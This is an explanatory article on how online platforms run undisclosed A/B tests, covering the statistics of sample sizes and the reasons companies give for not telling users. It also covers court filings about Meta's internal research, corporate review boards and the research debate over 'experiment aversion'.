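# Undisclosed A/B testing on private platforms, user autonomy and manipulation

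## How a platform runs an A/B test

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on a live product. A company randomly divides some of its users into groups, gives each group a different version of a page, a feed, a price or a feature, and compares what the groups then do. The treatment group gets the changed version, and the control group keeps the existing one. Search engines, shops, social networks and video sites all use the method. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of tests at Microsoft alone at 100,000 a year.

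Companies seldom tell users about these tests, partly for scientific reasons and partly for commercial ones, and people disagree about whether this wrongs anyone. Much of the disagreement is about whether a company that tests changes on people without their knowledge respects their autonomy, meaning their capacity to live and choose by their own reasons.

### From an idea to a decision

Suppose a social network has 500 million daily users, and an employee proposes a new layout for the opening screen. The team could just argue about the proposal, but people who run tests have learned to distrust their hunches. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's system improved the metric they were meant to improve. It also cites Netflix, which considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong.

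The team builds the layout and chooses a metric, the quantity it will use to judge the result. It is hard to find a metric that moves within a week or two and still predicts what the company wants over years. A search engine that gives worse results receives more queries at first, since people have to search again, so a team that judged itself by queries would mistake worse results for an improvement. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend repeat visits instead. Social platforms often measure engagement, or how much people use a product, through visits, time spent, clicks, likes or replies. The team in this example picks next-day return, the share of users who open the app again the following day.

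Teams also watch other numbers, such as crashes and loading times, in case a change that improves the chosen metric makes something else worse. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once tested advertisements with extra links to pages on the advertiser's site, aiming to raise revenue per user without lowering engagement. Revenue rose, but the measures of user behaviour got worse and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the larger advertisements took up more of the screen. Bing could make up for the lost space by showing fewer advertisements per search. Even then, the change brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, and its effect on users was neutral.

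Next the software assigns users to groups at random. It often does this by combining the account number with the name of the test and scrambling them into a number from 0 to 99. For example, accounts with numbers below 50 might get the new layout while the rest keep the old one. The same account always produces the same number, so a user who returns the next day sees the same version. On sites without a login, the software relies on a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so a person who visits by phone and by laptop may be placed in both groups.

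Platforms assign users to groups at random because users who differ in one respect usually differ in others. For example, users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more errors and also tend to stay. Random assignment spreads heavy and light users evenly over both groups, so a later difference between the groups must come from the new layout or from luck.

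Both groups use the app over the same days, for at least a full week, because people behave differently at weekends. The team then subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's and calculates how large a difference chance alone could plausibly have produced. It also checks that the software ran the test correctly. Kohavi and colleagues describe how the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on a box asking for donations. The estimated effect was minus 15%, which the staff found hard to believe. An outside statistician noticed that the groups were uneven. A bug had let the treatment group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100% when it should have stayed at 50%.

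If the result holds up and nothing else has gotten worse, the team releases the layout to everyone. Otherwise, the team drops or revises it. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (Auer, Ros and colleagues, 2021), a review of 128 papers, describes the process as a cycle in which the result of one test suggests the idea for the next.

### Why tests need so many people

Before it starts, the team has to decide how many users to include. The usual rule of thumb is

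n ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

where n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric (how much it differs from user to user) and δ is the smallest difference that the team wants to be able to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of users who do the thing in question.

If 50.0% of users now return the next day and the team wants to detect a rise to 50.2%, it needs about a million users in each group. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the square of the difference is 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.000004. Sixteen times the variance, divided by the squared difference, is 1,000,000.

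The 16 comes from two conventions. Companies usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Meeting both conditions requires a true difference of about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured gap between the groups. The squared standard error is 2σ² ÷ n, so n has to be 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ δ², and 2 × 2.8² is a little under 16. With a million users in each group, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, and the team will treat a gap of more than about 0.14 points as real.

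Because the rule divides by the square of the difference, the number of users needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take 40,000 users per group, and a rise from 50% to 50.1% would take four million.

A change of 0.2 points means one extra return among every 500 users, far too little for any of them to notice, but a million more returns every day across 500 million users. Large companies spend most of their effort on gains of about this size. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have worked on testing at large firms, put the typical relative improvement at under 1% (a rise from 50.0% to 50.2% is 0.4% in relative terms). At Airbnb, 250 tests of search ranking over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who booked by 6% in total, and the average successful test contributed 0.3%.

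Small samples can be very misleading. In 2023 a marketing journal published a test with 919 visits in which rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites, with roughly two to three million users on each. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was large enough to rule out chance. *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments*, a 2016 post by Twitter engineers, describes a tool that calculates, before a test begins, how large a group staff need.

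### Gradual release, overlapping tests and backtests

A careful team introduces an untried version gradually. It might start with 1% of users, look for crashes and steep falls in the main metrics, and then widen the test in steps. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend an even split between treatment and control after this early period, because that split gives the most precise answer for a given number of people.

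Two groups of a million users make up only 0.4% of a platform with 500 million, so the platform can run many tests at once on separate users. Most modern systems also let tests overlap, so that a single user takes part in several. Because the software assigns users at random separately for each test, users in one test's treatment group are spread evenly across both groups of every other test, and the effects of the other tests cancel out. But two changes can interact. If one test turns the text grey and another turns the background grey, each may do well alone, but users who get both cannot read the page, so engineers check pairs of tests for such interactions. Overlap also means that the product hardly has a standard version any more, since twenty tests with two versions each allow more than a million combinations.

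Users can also affect one another. If a new feature leads users in the treatment group to send more messages, their friends in the control group receive more, and the comparison understates or distorts the feature's effect. One remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same group.

Some effects take longer to appear than an ordinary test lasts. People may click on a new button because it is new and ignore it a month later. To measure the lasting effect, a company can run a backtest, in which it releases the change to most users, keeps a small group on the old version, and compares the two for as long as it likes. About half a million people, or 0.1% of the platform in the example, would be enough to detect the same rise of 0.2 points, because the other group is so large that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small one.

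YouTube does something similar in the tool that lets video creators test titles and thumbnails (the small preview pictures). According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, the company may keep a small percentage of viewers out of a test. These viewers see only the default title and thumbnail, and YouTube leaves them out of the result it gives the creator.

### What companies test

*A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 141 studies and found that the tests mainly targeted algorithms, visual elements and workflows, such as the steps of a checkout. An earlier survey, by two of the researchers who wrote the Auer and colleagues review, found more reports of visual changes than of algorithmic ones. Both count published papers, and companies choose what to publish, so neither gives the true proportions.

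The easiest changes to picture are those to the interface, such as a new button colour, a reworded prompt or a different number of steps to close an account. A user may notice such a change, especially if a friend's screen looks different.

A ranking algorithm decides which posts, videos or search results a person sees and in what order. A test of one does not change how the screen looks. The treatment group might see more posts from strangers, or fewer posts with links, but every feed is already personalized, so users have no standard feed to compare theirs with.

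In a price test, some customers see a higher price or a smaller discount than others for the same thing. Price tests are hard to interpret in markets where buyers compete, because a lower price for the treatment group changes what is left for the control group.

Companies can test safety features the same way, such as a warning in front of a suspicious link or a limit on messages from strangers to teenagers' accounts. A company might use reports of abuse as the metric and also track engagement in case the feature drives people away. The control group doesn't have the feature during the test.

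### What a user can see

A user in an A/B test sees one version of the product, with no label marking it as a test and no view of the alternative. The company could tell users three things: that they are in a test and in which group (assignment), what the company hopes to achieve (purpose), and what it found (result). For the new opening screen, the assignment would be "you have the new layout", the purpose "we want more people to come back the next day", and the result "the share who came back rose by 0.2 points". A company can reveal any one of these and withhold the others. A general statement in the terms of service that the company runs experiments reveals none of them for any particular test.

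Creators who use YouTube's tool for testing titles and thumbnails know more about the test than their viewers do. A creator supplies up to three versions, and YouTube divides the audience among them. The test lasts up to two weeks, and the version with the most watch time wins. The creator knows the test's purpose and gets a report of the result, while the viewer sees only one title and one thumbnail. YouTube has said that it shows each account the same thumbnail throughout a test so that nobody clicks on the same video twice by mistake. As a result, a viewer with one account never sees the other versions. YouTube (2025) counted over 15 million thumbnail tests in September of that year. A year later, its combined count for titles and thumbnails was more than 40 million.

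In September 2026 the company announced that creators would also be able to test the videos themselves, with up to three cuts of each, to find out which opening holds viewers best. Spider's Web's *Ten sam film na YouTubie, trzy różne wersje* (2026), a Polish news report, describes both this and a feature that will fit thumbnails to individual viewers' tastes. The latter is personalisation, in which the system picks a version based on what it predicts about the viewer, whereas an A/B test assigns versions at random. A viewer would have trouble telling which method had selected the version they saw.

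*Neal Mohan bets YouTube's future on brand deals and 35-country affiliates* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that most of the newly announced tools had no release date. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee (MKBHD on YouTube) expects the video tests to start in 2027 and has asked other creators not to use them. According to *Dear Software Makers* (Nielsen, 2026), Brownlee asks whether viewers will know that a video is part of a test, how people reading the comments can tell whether the commenters saw the same version, and what happens to a link that points to a particular moment. He put such questions to YouTube engineers, who had few answers. According to *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video* (Heer, 2026), they did say that the versions would have to be similar and that an AI system would judge whether they were similar enough.

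The complaint predates the YouTube plan. *YouTube Testing Everything* (Enns, 2026) quotes the writer Marcin Wichary, who asks how anyone can trust an app that seems to change every week without announcement and looks different to other people. With video, viewers will at least sometimes discover the difference because they talk to each other in the comments. Heer expects many confused comments about things that happened in only one version.

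## Why companies do not tell users about the tests

People who run or study A/B tests give several reasons for not telling users. Some are scientific, since a notice might change how people behave or make the groups less distinct. Others concern competitors, lawsuits and bad publicity. A reason may justify hiding some details of a test but not others. For example, a company might need to conceal who is in which group while a test runs and still be able to publish the result a month later.

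### People may behave differently if they know

Between 1924 and 1933, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago found that a group of workers produced more while managers supervised them closely for a research programme. The "Hawthorne effect" now means any change in behaviour that comes from people knowing they are being studied. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* gathered 19 studies designed to measure it. Most found some effect, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers could say little about how large it is or when it occurs.

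*Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* recounts a study in which Schwartz and colleagues sent five postcards to a random sample of household electricity customers, first telling and then reminding them that they were in a study of electricity use. Their monthly use fell by 2.7%. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* describes an early study that moved foremen between seven work groups and told the workers about the research ten weeks later. Productivity rose briefly before the announcement and rose more, also briefly, after it, but the reviewers consider the data poor by modern standards. *Healthcare Utilization Unchanged in the Control Arm of a Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) found no change in how much care the control group used. None of these studies involved a platform, and a postcard about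 electricity may make people feel guilty about waste, which a notice about a screen layout would not.

Platforms often look for improvements of under 1%, so an effect of 2.7% could swamp the one they want to measure, depending on who gets the notice. In the example of the new opening screen, next-day return rises from 50.0% to 50.2%. Suppose a notice makes people curious enough to add another percentage point. If both groups get the same notice, the figures become 51.0% and 51.2%, and the difference is still 0.2 points. If only the treatment group gets it, the figures are 50.0% and 51.2%, and the team measures an effect six times the true one.

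Even a notice that is identical for both test groups can distort the results if it explains the purpose of the test. Users who know that the company is counting return visits might come back out of curiosity or stay away in protest, and one group might do so more than the other. In *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* (2018), Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, gives the example of an employer that wants to know whether people with low retirement savings would save more if they knew what colleagues of a similar age were saving. The employer sends some employees a letter with this information and others a letter without it. Meyer argues that explaining the two letters beforehand would change how people saved and ruin the comparison.

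This is a good argument for hiding the assignment and purpose of a particular test while it is running, but a much weaker one against a general notice that tests take place. Meyer's chapter suggests telling users that they may see a different version of a page from other users, and that the company may record how long they stay or what they click. Both groups would always know this, but nobody would know which behaviour mattered in which test. CITP's *On the Ethics of A/B Testing* (2014), from a research centre at Princeton, also proposed that users should generally know that a type of testing will happen. A reader replied that a paragraph in the terms of use falls far short of informed consent. Meyer accepts that almost nobody reads such terms, and suggests a separate document about research with a short quiz to check that users have understood it.

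Doubts about validity can also come up after a study has ended. In 2020 Facebook's owner, Meta, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents recorded that people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts suing Meta allege that the company then called off further work and blamed the findings on negative media coverage. Legal Reader reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the study a pilot that tried and failed to overcome expectation effects, meaning that participants' beliefs about what would happen influenced their answers.

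That is a reasonable worry, because people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so. But a Meta employee insisted privately that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta could have published the result along with its doubts. Since it didn't, outsiders learned of the study only through the lawsuit.

### Users could compare versions

Users who learn that another version exists may try to get it. On a site without a login, deleting a cookie may be enough to move them to the other group. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of each group end up with the other group's layout. The return rate falls from 50.20% to 50.18% in the treatment group and rises from 50.00% to 50.02% in the control group, so the measured difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16 percentage points. To detect it, the team would need about 1.6 million users per group instead of one million. For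 a trivial change, though, hardly anyone would bother to switch.

Users can also distort a test without switching. Someone in the control group who hears that friends have a better version may get annoyed and use the app less. The new version would then look better than it is.

These are reasons to hide assignment during the test. They are weaker where the software assigns versions by account, since a user can't switch versions by deleting a cookie. Saying only that the company runs tests also gives users no particular version to look for.

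A notice that lets people leave the test causes a different problem, because those who stay may differ from those who leave. Meyer suggests that companies could try changes on willing users first, then extend the promising ones to wider groups. The early results might not hold for everyone, but the company would learn something before it involved people who had not volunteered.

### Too many tests for separate notices

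Meyer argues that asking Facebook users to read and accept a consent document in a window at every visit would soon destroy the platform. According to figures cited in Meyer's chapter, a Facebook user was in about ten experiments at a time, and a Bing user in about 15. Google ran 100 to 200 experiments a day in 2011 and over 10,000 a year by 2016. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Kohavi, Tang and Xu draw on their work at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, each of which runs more than 20,000 experiments a year.

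She is surely right about pop-up windows, but a company could put the same information on a page that users visit only if they want to. The software already works out which group each user belongs to, so a settings page could list a user's current tests. Such a page would reveal assignments while the tests were running, with all the problems this causes, but listing only finished tests would avoid this. Staff would have to write descriptions that outsiders could understand, which takes time, and most of the entries would interest nobody.

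The large number of tests is less of an obstacle to publishing results, because a company can release them in bulk. In *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments*, Liu, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) searched for public data from online experiments and found only 13 datasets, some of which were teaching examples with artificial data. One of the 13 contains 32,487 experiments from the media site Upworthy, covering January 2013 to April 2015. It gives totals for each group, so it doesn't expose any individual's behaviour. Liu and colleagues also released data from several experiments at ASOS, an online fashion retailer where some of them worked. Their survey suggests that bulk release is rare, though it leaves out the many single results that companies describe in papers and talks.

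### Competitors and customers

When a company releases a new feature, its rivals can see the feature but not how much it earned or which alternatives failed. Most ideas fail, so a list of failures would save rivals a lot of work. Successes can be worth a great deal. In *Can I A/B Test That?*, Kohavi (2023) describes a test at Amazon in 2004, when he was its director of data mining and personalization. The treatment group saw search results based on what earlier customers had bought after searching for the same words. After a few rounds of changes, the feature raised Amazon's revenue by 3%, or hundreds of millions of dollars.

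With that much money involved, a company understandably wants to keep a test's purpose and result secret for a while, but their commercial value fades. Kohavi first described the Amazon test publicly in 2009, about five years after it happened. Competition is also a poor reason for hiding which version a user has been assigned, since a rival can open an account and look at the screen. It is hard to know how often companies stay silent because they fear competitors, since they can cite that fear for almost any result.

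Sometimes a company has more to lose if its customers find out. Meyer describes how the casino company Caesars tested two sets of otherwise identical slot machines. One set kept 5% of the money players put in, and the other kept 7%. Gary Loveman, who ran the company, had calculated that a person would have to play for about forty hours to be confident of noticing the difference. Players used both sets equally often and lost more on the 7% machines, which raised gross profit by 40%. Caesars then adopted the higher rate in all its casinos.

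An online platform could run a similar test to see how high a fee, or how many advertisements, users would accept without noticing. Telling users about the test would spoil the measurement and also threaten the profit, which depends on their not knowing. The company therefore has a lasting reason to hide the assignment, the purpose and the result, but not one that users should accept. Meyer adds that an acceptable price doesn't become unacceptable because it is part of an experiment, so any wrong would lie in the price or in the concealment.

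### Results can become evidence in court

A randomised test can show that a product caused harm, which is what someone suing the company needs to prove. The best evidence that this worries companies comes from Meta, though it concerns research in general, not A/B tests specifically. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, ruled on four internal documents from late 2022 and 2023. In two of them, Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers to remove material showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. Another was about the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

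Companies can normally keep legal advice confidential. Williams refused to protect these documents because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta disagreed with the ruling and denied deleting or destroying any findings.

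Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, defend Meta in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram, LLC* (2026). They argue that lawyers routinely advise clients on how to word documents and reduce the risk of lawsuits. They also point out that two California courts looked at the same documents in January 2026 and let Meta keep them confidential. One of those courts noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still exist. The D.C. Court of Appeals nevertheless declined in July to overturn Williams's order because it saw no clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

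The other California court held that a company's lawyers may advise it in confidence on what to study and whether to publish, provided that the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. A company can therefore lawfully take advice and then say nothing. Fear of lawsuits is mainly a reason to withhold results, and it remains one after the test ends. It may also discourage staff from recording a test's purpose or measuring harm.

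### Publicity brings backlash

Facebook had tested changes on its users for years without controversy, according to *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year*. That changed in June 2014, when researchers from Facebook and Cornell University caused outrage by publishing an experiment that had altered how much emotional content people saw. If they had not published the result, there would probably have been no scandal. That October, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer, wrote in *Research at Facebook* that the company had been "unprepared for the reaction". He said it should have considered non-experimental methods, had more senior people review the study, and explained more clearly why and how it did the research.

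Managers elsewhere have similar fears about debriefing, which means telling people after a study that they were in it. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer describes how economists help companies run experiments on their employees. The economists' universities sometimes require a debriefing, and some managers refuse because they expect employees to be outraged. The experiment then doesn't happen, and the manager picks the policy that seems best and applies it to everyone. Meyer says she has no data on whether employees would be outraged.

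Meyer and five colleagues warned in 2014 that harsh criticism would drive this kind of research underground. Her later chapter explains that a company can run the same experiment as routine quality improvement and never publish it. The prediction is plausible, but Meyer doesn't compare the number of published experiments before and after 2014. Schroepfer said that Facebook would continue to publish, and announced a website for its academic papers. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, reported that the company's researchers were still publishing in peer-reviewed journals. Neither gave numbers, so it remains uncertain whether companies published fewer experiments after the backlash. A count would also have to separate papers about testing methods from papers about effects on people, since a company could publish many of the first while holding back the second.

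A company that fears a backlash has a motive to hide everything about a test, including that it took place. Such a company assumes that users would object if they knew, which is a strange reason not to tell them. Companies may reply that these objections are mistaken, but they could still make that case openly.

### Telling users afterwards

Telling users about a test after it ends cannot change what they did during it, so the scientific arguments give little reason to hide the result. They can justify a delay if the company plans to repeat the test or is still running a backtest. A debriefing might also make users more suspicious in later tests, but any honest account of how the product works might do the same.

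Meyer defends many low-risk tests without consent but still favours debriefing. She argues that a company is sometimes ethically obliged at least to publish what it found, especially if it tested people without consent, exposed them to some added risk, learned something important and then decided not to change anything. Users could then consider the result when deciding whether to keep using the product. Most tests of layouts and colours would not meet these conditions, so companies would have fewer tests to report.

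Meyer's example of a more open company is Riot Games, the maker of the online game League of Legends. Riot ran randomised tests of ways to reduce harassment and rudeness among players, and she thinks other companies should be as open about their tests as Riot was. As far as she knows, Riot did not get anything close to informed consent for each test. So a company can tell users a lot about its tests without asking permission for every one.

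### Review inside the company

Few laws require a company to tell users about a particular test, and the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, mostly applies to federally funded work. Some companies have set up their own reviews. According to Meyer's chapter, Google has had an "experiment council" since about 2007, in which engineers check proposed tests against a short list of good practices. Staff then discuss the results at a forum open to all employees. The council deals mainly with design and statistics, but Meyer considers these ethical matters too, because a badly designed test exposes people to risk without teaching anyone anything. Microsoft and the fitness-tracker company Fitbit have sent some projects to outside ethics boards and reviewed the rest internally.

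Facebook has described its process in more detail. In 2014 Schroepfer announced new guidelines, training and a review panel. By 2016, according to Jackman, employees had to submit every research proposal to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as a change in the size or colour of a button. Studies of very personal matters or of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, went to five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. They considered the benefits and risks, sometimes consulted outsiders, and all had to agree before the research could begin.

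The five were Facebook employees, and the company declined to name them, according to a 2016 summary by the Benton Institute. Managers could approve some proposals without consulting the group. In 2014 the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School had objected that nobody could judge the promised review without knowing who the reviewers were and when they would waive informed consent. Jackman's description resolves only part of this objection. It omits how many proposals the group rejected or changed, and it includes no step for telling users. In 2018 Meyer still found that very little was known about such reviews, including how common they were. Meyer added that company review boards are almost always advisory, and that management makes the final decision.

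The review process Kohavi recommended in 2023 works only if someone on the team proposing a test notices a problem. He advises teams to ask whether the test is legal, whether it is ethical, and whether the company would release the change to everyone if it did well. Staff should go to an internal review board if they have ethical doubts, or if they want to test something extreme just to learn from it, as he thinks Facebook did in its emotion study. Some people also considered it unethical when an experiment deliberately slowed Bing down for some users, but Kohavi thinks what Microsoft learned about the importance of speed outweighed the short-term harm. *Ethics in Controlled Experiments* (2020), a chapter of his book with Tang and Xu, also relies on staff to notice problems, and offers questions to help them decide when to seek expert advice.

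It is unclear how much of Facebook's 2016 process is still in use. The D.C. ruling describes lawyers intervening in Meta's research in 2022 and 2023 because of lawsuits but does not mention the group of five.

Meyer's chapter recommends that company boards include outside ethicists and ordinary users, partly because employees forget what outsiders don't know. The reaction to the emotion study showed that many users did not know an algorithm chose which posts they saw. They thought Facebook showed them everything their friends posted, newest first, so the experiment seemed a much bigger intervention to them than to the people who ran it.

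## The view that ordinary testing needs no notice

Companies change their products all the time without asking users, and few people think a social network needs permission to move a button or reorder every feed overnight. Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argue that a company that may make such a change for everybody may also make it for a random half of its users and compare the results. The test exposes fewer people to a change that could turn out badly, and the company learns what it would otherwise have to guess. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of accepting the overnight change but objecting to the test.

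Meyer and Chabris made the argument in the New York Times the same year, in response to the outrage over Facebook's emotion study and a test at the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid had briefly told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm predicted otherwise.

### The two letters

Their main example is the employer mentioned earlier, who can send staff either the usual letter about retirement savings or one that adds what colleagues of a similar age are saving. The chief executive suspects that the added figures would lead people to save more. She could put them in everyone's letter, but if savings then rose, she wouldn't know whether the letter was responsible, since wages or share prices might have changed in the same year. To find out, she has to send each letter to a random half of the staff. The argument that she may do so has four premises:

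1. She may send everyone the ordinary letter, on a hunch or for no reason at all.
2. She may equally send everyone the letter with the colleagues' savings.
3. Nobody knows which letter would help employees more.
4. If she sends each letter to a random half, every employee gets a letter that she could have sent to everybody, and she learns which one works.

Therefore, the comparison is no more objectionable than sending either letter to everyone, and it is usually the better choice.

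Meyer answers the objection that the employees never agreed to take part by pointing out that they didn't agree to the company-wide letter either. They couldn't have given informed consent to the letter's effects, she argues, because nobody knew what those were. She also distrusts people who make such decisions on instinct. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, she says that people don't become chief executives by magically knowing in advance what works.

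Meyer applies the same reasoning to Facebook. Before the emotion study, academics had reached conflicting conclusions about how the News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the site, affected people. Some thought friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives, some thought gloomy posts made them sad, and others thought the feed had no real effect. Only Facebook could run a randomised test large enough to settle the question. Meyer thinks Facebook showed users more respect by testing for possible harm than it would have by ignoring the evidence of it.

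### Which tests the argument covers

Meyer defends a test only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be low. The company must be studying how its own product or policy affects the people who use it, so that those who bear the risk also stand to benefit from the answer. And it may skip consent only because asking would spoil the results, not because asking is inconvenient. She excludes tests that serve an unrelated scientific question and tests of how to extract more money from users.

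The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract money, and asked how anyone could tell the acceptable tests from the others without notice. Meyer replied that the article had set limits on which tests were acceptable but had left open who should check them. In other writing she has called for people with no stake in a study to review it beforehand, especially when the subjects can't weigh the risks for themselves. That meets Calo's objection only if the review happens, since users who don't know about a test can't check whether it stays within her limits.

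Meyer also thinks companies should not engage in some practices at all, even to test them. If Facebook adjusted its feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it, not to measure how well it worked. She would go further than current practice and require tests of some kinds of risky products on small groups before a general release, as regulators do for new drugs.

The new opening screen from the earlier example carries little risk, but whether it meets the condition about benefit is less clear. The company learns which layout brings people back, and this helps users only if coming back is good for them.

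### Do people object to experiments as such?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) examined how common the A/B illusion is. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, most of them US residents recruited online. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some read that he has the precautions printed on the back of every doctor's badge, and they gave this an average rating of 3.93. Others read that he hangs a poster in every treatment room, which averaged 4.35. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, which averaged 2.74. The researchers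 call this the A/B effect. Others call it experiment aversion, the tendency to object more to comparing two policies than to imposing either one on everyone.

They then tried seven scenarios outside hospitals and found the effect in all but one. The table gives the percentage of participants who rated each decision inappropriate. The last column adds together the percentages for the two policies.

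| Scenario in Meyer and colleagues | Policy A | Policy B | Test of A against B | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
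| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 39.5 |

Participants also explained their ratings, and Meyer and colleagues sorted the explanations from four of the experiments. Of those who had read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy, although none of the scenarios mentioned consent. Another 24% objected to experimenting on people, often with phrases such as "guinea pigs". Only one of the 791 people who had read about an untested policy described it that way.

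About one participant in ten wrote that they trusted the expert to know the answer already, usually to defend an untested policy. Explaining the purpose of the test did little to reassure participants. Those who read that the hospital director would later adopt whichever method saved more lives rated the test about the same as those who didn't. Healthcare providers at Geisinger, the health system where Meyer works, reacted much like the general public.

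### Why another team found the opposite

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reports six studies in which people judged either changes a company might make or experiments testing those changes. Participants found an experiment acceptable when every change it tested was acceptable, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If one of the changes was unacceptable, they objected to the experiment too, but less strongly than to the change itself.

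In *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview published by Esade, the business school where he teaches, Uri Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People don't mind if the employer pays some of them to go and compares them with the rest. If it fines some of them for staying away, they object to the fine rather than the experiment.

The two teams' results seem to contradict each other, mostly because they compared the experiment with different things. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain this with desserts. Suppose that 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. If a restaurant serves everyone the dairy dessert, or everyone the peanut dessert, 30% object. If it assigns the desserts at random, 60% object because they might get the one they can't eat, even though none of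 them objects to experiments themselves.

The last column of the table shows how much of the objection to each test this could explain. For retirement plans, 19.4% objected to each policy and 36.8% to the test. If nearly all the people who disliked one policy were different from those who disliked the other, their objections would account for the full 36.8%. The same is true of every other row except poverty, where objections to the test exceed the combined objections to the policies by 0.3 percentage points. Some people dislike both policies, but these data can't show how many because each participant rated only one decision.

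Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap by asking 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario. They used the answers to pair up the original ratings, then took the lower rating in each pair. These lower ratings averaged 3.44 and the experiments scored 3.48, so the aversion disappeared in these seven scenarios. It remained in the hospital scenario and in one about a doctor choosing between blood pressure drugs, but Dietvorst's team thought those descriptions gave people other reasons to object. In the versions with a test, the hospital director knows of two life-saving reminders but gives each patient only one, and the doctor admits to not knowing which drug is better and may be conducting an illegal trial. Meyer's team did not accept that their analysis had been faulty.

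The results of Meyer's team are useful to a company that wants to know whether announcing a test will cause more trouble than announcing a new policy, because the public usually hears about one decision and not about the alternatives. Judging whether people are under an illusion requires the comparison that Mislavsky's team made, because someone who objects to fining staff, and therefore to a test that includes fines, has made no mistake.

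### Later studies

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them, side by side. In four of five scenarios, people rated the test lower, on average, than the policy they liked less. For retirement plans, the test averaged 3.36 and the less preferred policy 3.77. The exception was self-driving cars, where the test averaged 3.62 and the less preferred policy 3.31.

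The averages don't show how divided participants were. Across the five scenarios, 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three options, but 37% ranked it as the best. In a scenario about drugs at a walk-in clinic, 59% ranked the test as the best option even though its average rating was the lowest. About a quarter of participants called the test inappropriate while finding neither policy inappropriate, which is the clearest sign of the illusion Meyer described.

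In 2023, Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis published seven more studies, with participants from several Western countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found experiment aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six versions with different wording and more ways to answer. They concluded that it doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the six versions had changed too many things at once to show which one mattered. Participants had to rate several hospitals on six measures each, and may have stopped paying attention. Some measures did show aversion.

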